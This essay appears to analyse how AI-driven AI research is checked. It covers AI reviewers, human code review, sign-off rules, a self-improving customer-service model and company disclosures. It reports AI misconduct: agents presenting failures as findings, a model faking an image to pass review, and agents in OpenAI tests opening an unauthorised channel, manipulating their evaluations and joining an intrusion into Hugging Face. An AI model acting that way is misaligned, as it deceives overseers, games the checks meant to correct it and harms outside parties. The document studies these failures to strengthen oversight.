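The difference between the two rates is $J$, which in theory determines whether training on a noisy checker improves a model or makes it worse. $J$ was 0.18 with the ordinary prompt and 0.16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models reject more plans without making them better at telling good plans from bad.

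Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. Ho and colleagues used the researchers' verdicts as a second set of labels, and the models passed 64.8% of the proposals the researchers called unsound. The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the conference's labels on 260 of the 327 proposals, so they can be scored as another judge, although the study doesn't make this comparison.

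| Judge, on the same 327 proposals | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 83.5% | 65.3% | 0.18 |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 26.7% | 15.8% | 0.11 |
| Best model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt) | 83.2% | 45.6% | 0.38 |
| Human researchers | 58% | 8% | 0.50 |

The researchers were clearly better than the average model and somewhat better than the best one, but they rejected two in five of the proposals that the conference's reviewers thought sound. Some of their advantage could come from sharing the reviewers' habits of judgement, because both groups belong to the same profession. Some of their disagreement with the reviewers is probably legitimate, since the reviewers had seen the results. All twelve models are older than the current generation.

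### Grading an agent's research

A finished piece of research is even harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment answers it and whether the result is new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference, and gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't look up the answer. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

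The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. But the agents tried their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One grader said that concluding "there are no signals" from a few failed signals was a proof by example. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness had much the same problems.

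The agents' built-in AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and its final reports named most of the faults that the human experts thought serious. However, it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the rest. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

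Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, but the knowledge they gained made their grading informative. Kirgis and colleagues report that they studied only two papers because each review took an expert days. Their team also spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

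A two-day expert review at $120 an hour costs $1,920. If half of an agent's research claims are wrong and the expert catches 60% of those, then under the expected-cost rule, the review is worth paying for when acting on a wrong claim would waste more than $6,400, about twice each agent's budget for model use. A company about to base a large training run on the result should therefore pay for the review. If the result only suggests another small experiment, running the experiment would be cheaper.

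Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. One of those mistakes shows why someone has to check how a result was produced. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

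*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including those two, and none met the employee standard. A model whose work falls short may also fail to see that a person's version is better. If the gate in a self-improving loop let such a model choose between its own version and a better human one, the model would tend to keep its own, and further rounds of self-review wouldn't reveal the mistake.

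AI judges were too generous on freelance work as well. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and people decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When its makers tried replacing those people with an AI judge, it ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That would mean nearly two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed should have failed. In one, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and a reviewer had to open the flawed 3D model to catch it.

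Text is easy to polish, so a reviewer who runs the code has an advantage over one who only reads the paper. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 AI agents produced 936 papers in 12 weeks. Running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers missed when they saw only the text. In a smaller example from *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI reviewer inside the research loop rated five papers 5.0 out of 5 for how easily a reader could verify them, while two outside models gave averages of 4.3 and 2.8. The inside reviewer had the full records and saw earlier drafts, which may explain some of the gap.

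### How well do people review AI-written work?

Most agent-written code gets little human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents, so a person had reviewed about one in six.

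In projects where both agents and people submit code, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues also count remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" as human review, so a recorded review is weak evidence that anybody read the code.

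Human review of agent-written changes has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But the paper also cites a study that found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects now send more changes to reviewers who read each one less carefully, though Agarwal and colleagues treat them as conflicting.

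It also matters who does the reviewing. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. That developer knows what the change is for, but has a reason to want it accepted and may share any misunderstanding behind the request. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code appears to get more independent review than human code if such reviews are counted as independent, and less if they are not.

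These studies report counts of reviews and comments, but not how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knew which changes were bad. The developer of a self-improving system would need to know the share of defects that reviewers catch, which is $d$ in the expected-cost rule. One way to estimate it is to slip some changes with known faults into the queue. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error from about 46% to 72%. In the first example, a review would be worth between $46 and $72, which is close enough for most decisions. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers had started approving changes out of habit.

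Careful expert readers also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Much of that disagreement probably concerns borderline papers, where a wrong decision also matters less. Still, one person's approval of a research result is much less reliable than a proof check.

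### Where AI reviewers do better

AI reviewers can read everything. In Duma and colleagues' data, an agent was the only reviewer for most of the agents' changes that received any review. An AI reviewer can also reread a paper each time its author revises it, as in the shadow evaluations, where an expert needed days for a single pass.

Models are good at catching glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six training runs in which a model had learned to exploit its judge. The average model in *SoundnessBench* also rejected far fewer sound proposals than the human researchers did, but only by approving nearly everything. Approving too much may still be better than rejecting too much when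 missing a good idea is worse than running a wasted experiment.

Models can also help human reviewers. Ho and colleagues cite a randomised study of about 20,000 ICLR reviews in which feedback from a language model made people's reviews clearer and easier to act on. The record is mixed in code review, where *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* cites earlier work showing that developers leave roughly 60–70% of AI reviewers' comments unresolved. Some of those comments may be right but ignored. Still, a reviewer who has to read three comments to find one worth acting on will save less time than you would expect from the number of comments.

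These strengths make AI reviewers better suited to a first pass than to a final decision. An AI reviewer can return a change with an obvious fault before a person sees it. Its approval deserves less weight, because AI reviewers tended to approve too much both in *SoundnessBench* under an ordinary prompt and on the Remote Labor Index.

### The case for less human review

Some developers think people should stop reviewing most AI-written code. Agarwal and colleagues collected the arguments from a sample of 3,100 blog posts and forum threads. These developers argue that agents write code faster than people can read it, so human review delays the work. They would use AI reviewers instead or let the agent check its own work.

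They have good arguments. A reviewer who is busy 99% of the time adds a day to every change, and tired or hurried people approve things they haven't read. Better models also make fewer mistakes. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. If $p$ falls from 5% to 1%, the review in the first example is worth $12, which is less than the $60 it costs.

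But faster agents also make more changes. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% while output grows from 1,000 changes to 10,000, the number of bad changes doubles from 50 to 100. Reviewing all 10,000 changes would cost $600,000 and prevent $120,000 in losses. Reviewing none would leave $200,000 of damage, twice what an unreviewed system caused before. It is better to spend the money on tests that run on every change and reserve human review for cases where a single mistake would be very expensive. Models may also get more access and harder jobs as they improve, in which case $L$ rises while $p$ falls.

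A reviewer who misses 40% of bad changes is still useful if she catches some that the tests and the model miss. *SoundnessBench* gives some reason to expect that she will, since the researchers passed 8% of the unsound proposals and the average model passed 65%. The right comparison is between the machine checks alone and the same checks with a person added. A developer whose reviewers catch nothing extra should stop paying for them, but needs planted faults or a similar test to find out whether that is the case.

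The expected-cost rule treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the understanding a team gradually loses when it skips review. People learn how a system works by reviewing its code. Developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample worry about "comprehension debt", the growing gap between what a system does and what anyone on the team understands. A team that has stopped reading its agent's changes may have nobody able to judge an important one. These are opinions, not measurements, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that repository studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. But the precaution takes little extra work, because the random audits described earlier already require an engineer to examine a sample of the changes that the loop approved by itself. Rotating that job around the team would keep more people in practice.

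## How do these rules fit into the oversight of automated AI development?

An AI company has to decide at many points, from writing code to releasing a model, whether models can approve their own work or need an outside check. One rule won't suit all of these decisions. An engineer can revert a bad merge in minutes, but a faulty change to a test can hide later mistakes, and a newly promoted model may start writing its successor's code.

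Suppose an agent rewrites the filter that removes low-quality documents from a company's training data. An engineer who approves the merge confirms that the code works. Somebody still has to decide whether to trust the experiment in which the new filter improved a small model, and whether to train the main model on the documents that remain. If the filter removes a format that an old test relies on, the agent may also propose a new test. The company then decides whether its staff and agents should use the resulting model, and later whether customers should.

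### Who should sign

Companies already do parts of this. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on its model Claude reads every proposed code change before it can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, people set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model that can't replace its previous version until a person approves.

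The last column of the table lists such current practices. The other columns are a proposal, based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Decision | Best outside check | Who should sign | Record to keep | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a code change | Tests the agent can't edit, plus random audits | The code's owner, for changes that are hard to reverse | Model version, test results, name of any human reader | Anthropic: an AI reviewer reads every change |
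| Believe an experiment | A rerun from the original code with new random seeds or data | A researcher who did not set the agent the task | The plan as it stood before the run, all runs including failures, the budget | Help Net Security: people assess results at OpenAI |
| Adopt training data or a reward | Correct answers for a random sample | The person responsible for the training run | Source of the labels, errors found in the sample | Jiang and colleagues: an outside model confirms failures, and a verifier checks repairs |
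| Change an evaluator | Old and new tests run on the same systems, including known good and bad ones | Someone outside the team whose system it scores | Both tests, the reason for the change, rescored results | Jiang and colleagues: a program rebuilds the test when company policy changes |
| Promote a model for internal use | A frozen held-out test, then a live comparison | A named person who answers for the deployment | Scores by category, reasons for approval, a version to restore | Jiang and colleagues: test, live comparison and human approval |
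| Release a model | An outside audit with access to the full evidence | A senior executive, after reading the audit | The auditor's findings, the company's reply, a list of what it withheld | Help Net Security: people decide at OpenAI |

Most code merges don't need a signature, for the reasons given in the last section. The exceptions are code that trains models, sets an agent's permissions or logs what agents do. Experiments should be signed by someone other than the researcher who set the task, because that researcher has a reason to want a good result. Whoever signs for rewards needs the correct answers to a sample of the problems, because the rewards alone don't reveal when a wrong answer was accepted.

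Evaluators need the strictest rule. No agent with a stake in a score should be able to change how it is calculated. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why. About 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system.

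Promoting a model to internal use deserves nearly as much care as releasing it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that AI systems doing research inside a company have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. If a company checks a model thoroughly only before releasing it, the model may already have helped to build the next one by then.

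### A customer-service model that learns from its failures

Jiang and colleagues describe a system that handles complaints in seven countries and regions for Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. GPT-5.4 used to do this work. Meituan wanted to replace it with a cheaper model of its own, a 31-billion-parameter model based on Google's open model Gemma. After initial training on old conversations, the new model went through five rounds of improvement, each with five steps.

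1. The current model serves some of the customers. An outside model looks for suspicious conversations and analyses them, and an independent reviewer challenges the analysis. The prompts leave out which model handled the conversation and any earlier quality score.
2. For each confirmed failure, the outside model decides what caused it. If the cause was a broken tool or a badly written instruction, staff repair that component and the failure doesn't enter training.
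3. If the customer-service model was at fault, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the smallest possible correction to its first wrong decision. An independent verifier accepts or rejects the correction.
4. The customer-service model answers again at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the same model, which has seen the diagnosis and the correction, acts as its teacher. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's.
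5. The new version attempts 559 simulated cases and then serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4. A person decides whether to promote it.

Cases that nobody can confirm in the first step are recorded as inconclusive or go to a person, and they never count as passes. The inspection also covers some borderline and low-suspicion conversations, because otherwise the outside model would keep finding only the kinds of failure it already looks for. This works somewhat like the random audits described earlier.

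Jiang and colleagues keep the diagnosis outside the trained model because they expect a model that diagnosed its own failures to reinforce its errors. The same bias could define both the problem and the correction. They also distinguish the causes of failures, because a model trained on failures produced by a broken tool would learn to work around the tool. In future they may let the model propose corrections, but they would keep inspection, diagnosis and verification outside it.

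These are good reasons, but the study doesn't test them, because the model doesn't diagnose itself in any of the runs. The table shows the results with outside diagnosis. The combined score is the average of the pass rate and 100 minus the failure rate, and a new version must score at least as high as the old one. GPT-5.4 scored 96.10.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated conversations with a confirmed failure | Combined score | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4, points |
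|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

By the end, the new model was about as popular with customers as GPT-5.4, and neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. Using it for every customer would cut the cost per order by 70.5%. It also had fewer than half as many confirmed failures as GPT-5.4, whose failure rate was 4.60%.

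The fall in failures is probably the least independent of these results, because the inspection procedure that finds failures for training also calculates the failure rate in the test. The training and test cases are separate, but the same inspector judges both, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what this inspector flags. The simulation checks whether a refund appears in the business records, and its pass rate rose by only 1.1 points. Jiang and colleagues have not yet compared the inspector's verdicts with those of human annotators, and they don't report how often the inspector assigns a failure to the wrong cause.

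A training method that they rejected shows why the gate needs more than one measure. It produced a model with a failure rate of 1.88%, slightly better than the final version's. That model handed conversations to human staff in the first turn, so it made few decisions that could be wrong, but it also passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

But an average also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another, as it did in round 5. In the simulation, a forbidden action counts as a failed case, just as a missed step does, so enough small improvements could offset a few serious violations. A separate limit on forbidden actions would prevent this.

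It's less clear what the human approval added. The version from round 1 went into service although its satisfaction gap was wider than its predecessor's. There may have been good reasons for this, since ratings were sparse in the early periods and GPT-5.4 was still serving other customers. However, Jiang and colleagues give no threshold for the live comparison, and they don't say what the approver looked at or whether anyone ever refused a version. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether the approval was a careful decision or a routine one.

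### What AI companies disclose

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review has become a bottleneck, so people evidently still review some of the code. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person has to approve every merge, which changes can skip human review, or how often the automated reviewer raises a false alarm.

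In a retrospective analysis, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had checked every change. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human checking. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes the engineers made, and Claude may be worse at finding errors in code that Claude wrote. By the definitions used here, Claude's review of code it wrote is a consensus signal, however thorough the review is.

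Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in a research session. The test used 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A copy of Claude that knew how the session ended compared the researcher's choice with the model's suggestion, and it preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common and the model decided every time, the judge would prefer its choice to the researcher's in about 42% of cases. As with overruling a majority vote, the benefit of following the model depends on knowing in advance when the original choice is wrong.

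In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. The rate was 29% for building the environments used to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those environments supply rewards and scores, so agents are still weak at some of the work where an unnoticed mistake does the most damage.

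Researchers don't always delegate the same mix of tasks, so part of the improvement may reflect which tasks they chose. They also have to check finished work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have about 84 minutes to check each of those days of work.

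OpenAI describes people as central to the process, and human ideas still seem to matter most. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of those who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's initial training said they had developed ideas with the coding agent Codex. None of this shows how much of the agents' work a person read before it took effect, or who can approve a change to a reward or a test.

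The most detailed outside look at an AI company's research so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant and that few of its contributions were fully autonomous. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remain in control of the process. Neither account breaks this control down by the kind of decision.

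METR's work shows that outside reviewers can find problems in a company's own account. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. In November, METR also found that the company's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

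But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. A second auditor with the same access could ease this conflict by checking the evidence without publishing it.

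The auditor's independence also matters. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but those companies give it access and free use of their models. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes METR as close to the industry it monitors. He also objects that METR's estimate relies on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which may be a poor guide to the rest of research, a limit METR also acknowledges.

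### When each agent leaves the checking to another

A company with too few human reviewers may ask a team of agents to check one another. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

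Adding reviewers can let more bad changes through if the reviewers rely on each other. Suppose one agent working alone catches 60% of bad changes. If three agents each catch only 20% because they rely on the others, together they will catch about 49%, even if their errors are independent. Similar models usually make correlated errors, so the real figure would probably be lower.

This supports putting one name, rather than "the team", in each row of the pipeline table. It shows only that having a safety lead reduces neglect, not that the lead's judgement is correct. The lead for a high-stakes decision should still be a person, because a company can hold a person to account, whereas it can copy or replace an agent at will.

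Törnberg reaches a similar view from research on human institutions and argues that responsibility has to rest with an identifiable person or organisation. He would separate the agents that produce work from those that judge it, and choose reviewers from different operators and model families where possible. Each reviewer would record an assessment before seeing the others, so that a confident first opinion can't sway the rest. Törnberg presents these as ideas to test, since rules that work for people may not work for agents. In Kohli's panels, models from different companies still made many of the same errors, so mixing model families may help only modestly.

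### What the rules require

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and concluded from its November report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, citing mainly what it expects from future models. Such a threshold applies to the company's overall rate of progress and doesn't by itself determine who has to approve a particular change.

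Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers the company's own models, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. If a gate rejects its change, a coding agent that followed the code would not look for another way to get the change in. This would make gates more dependable, but people would still have to build them. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

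In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company can hire an auditor without needing the auditor's approval to make changes, and an auditor who visits once a year will see most changes long after they have taken effect.

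As reported, none of these documents requires a person or an outside body to approve changes that AI makes to AI systems. A food-delivery company's procedure for updating its customer-service model is stricter on this point. The accord's minimum standards would be a natural place to add such a requirement. It could cover a short list of decisions, such as changing evaluators, changing training rewards and promoting a model for internal use. These decisions are rare enough for people to review, and they affect much of the later development. Requiring approval for every merge would create the kind of backlog described in the last section, and people would probably approve a lot of code they hadn't read.

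Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work whether automated research speeds up a little or a lot. They note that AI companies have no systematic way of reporting how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. If a company recorded the author, approver and computing budget for each decision in the table, it could report much of this information from its own records. Publishing totals would also reveal less about its methods than the evidence Anthropic withheld.

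Reporting can't replace approval, though. A company could truthfully disclose that agents make 95% of its changes and that nobody reads most of them.

### Research that people can't check

Every row of the pipeline table ends with a human signature, but a signature is of little use if the signer can't judge the evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues object that some safety research is too hard for people to check. For example, an agent might argue that a new training method will keep a much more capable model honest in situations that no test covers. Researchers can't check that argument by running a program, and those who would have to sign may not be able to follow it.

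People may approve such an argument anyway. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares them to a judge deciding bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI's case for an even more capable one.

One reply is to turn the question into something people can measure. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers asked whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People could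 check this score without following every step of the agents' work.

But the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. The company most needed to know whether the method would work on the models it sells, and the score, though easy to check, didn't settle that. A full-scale test can settle it for today's models but not for a model that doesn't exist yet, which is the case where Bowkis and colleagues' objection is hardest to answer.

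Törnberg's proposals for AI-run science offer another reply. Each finding would stay provisional, other agents would earn credit for trying to reproduce or refute it, and a correction would carry through to all later work that depended on it. This could uncover a mistake that at least one reviewer can see, but it can't help with one that every reviewer shares. A person could also judge a short, specific criticism more easily than a long proof.

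A more radical answer is to have AI do all the research on how to align AI. Conitzer thinks some help from capable models is sensible, but that full automation is close to a contradiction. Building the final automated safety researcher would be the last piece of safety work that people do, and they would have to get it right without its help. He adds that leading models have failed in new ways in the past two years, and that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated these failures.

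The remaining option is to refuse approval. In the customer-service system, a conversation that nobody can resolve never counts as a pass. A company could apply the same rule to safety arguments, so that one nobody outside the loop can assess doesn't count towards a promotion or a release. Some promising models might then wait indefinitely. The rule also depends on people admitting when they don't understand an argument, so the approval form should offer "I can't judge this" as an answer, with no penalty for choosing it.

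### Whether to run the loop at all

Some people think that no set of approvals would make full recursive self-improvement acceptable today. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity.

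Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, and others imagined systems that control factories or reason in ways people can't follow. He concludes that nobody yet has a clear way to think about the question, and he would want one before anyone starts. Approval at each step doesn't reassure him, because the process could become too fast or too complex for people to keep up.

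*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers take the growing use of AI inside leading companies as evidence that fully automated research is on the way, while sceptics regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software. If the sceptics are right, companies with strict gates will have spent some time and money on them, but if they are wrong, a company that waited for proof may have no working gates when it needs them.

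OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

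Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. These are serious obstacles to a worldwide pause, but weaker reasons for a company to keep every part of its own development loop running. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

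According to Anthropic, a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A company could set the same rules for its own loop before it needs to pause. For example, it might stop promoting models if an audit of 300 self-approved changes finds more than six serious errors, and resume only after it has fixed the cause and a new audit comes back clean. The auditor should decide whether those conditions hold, because the team that runs the loop will usually want to restart it.
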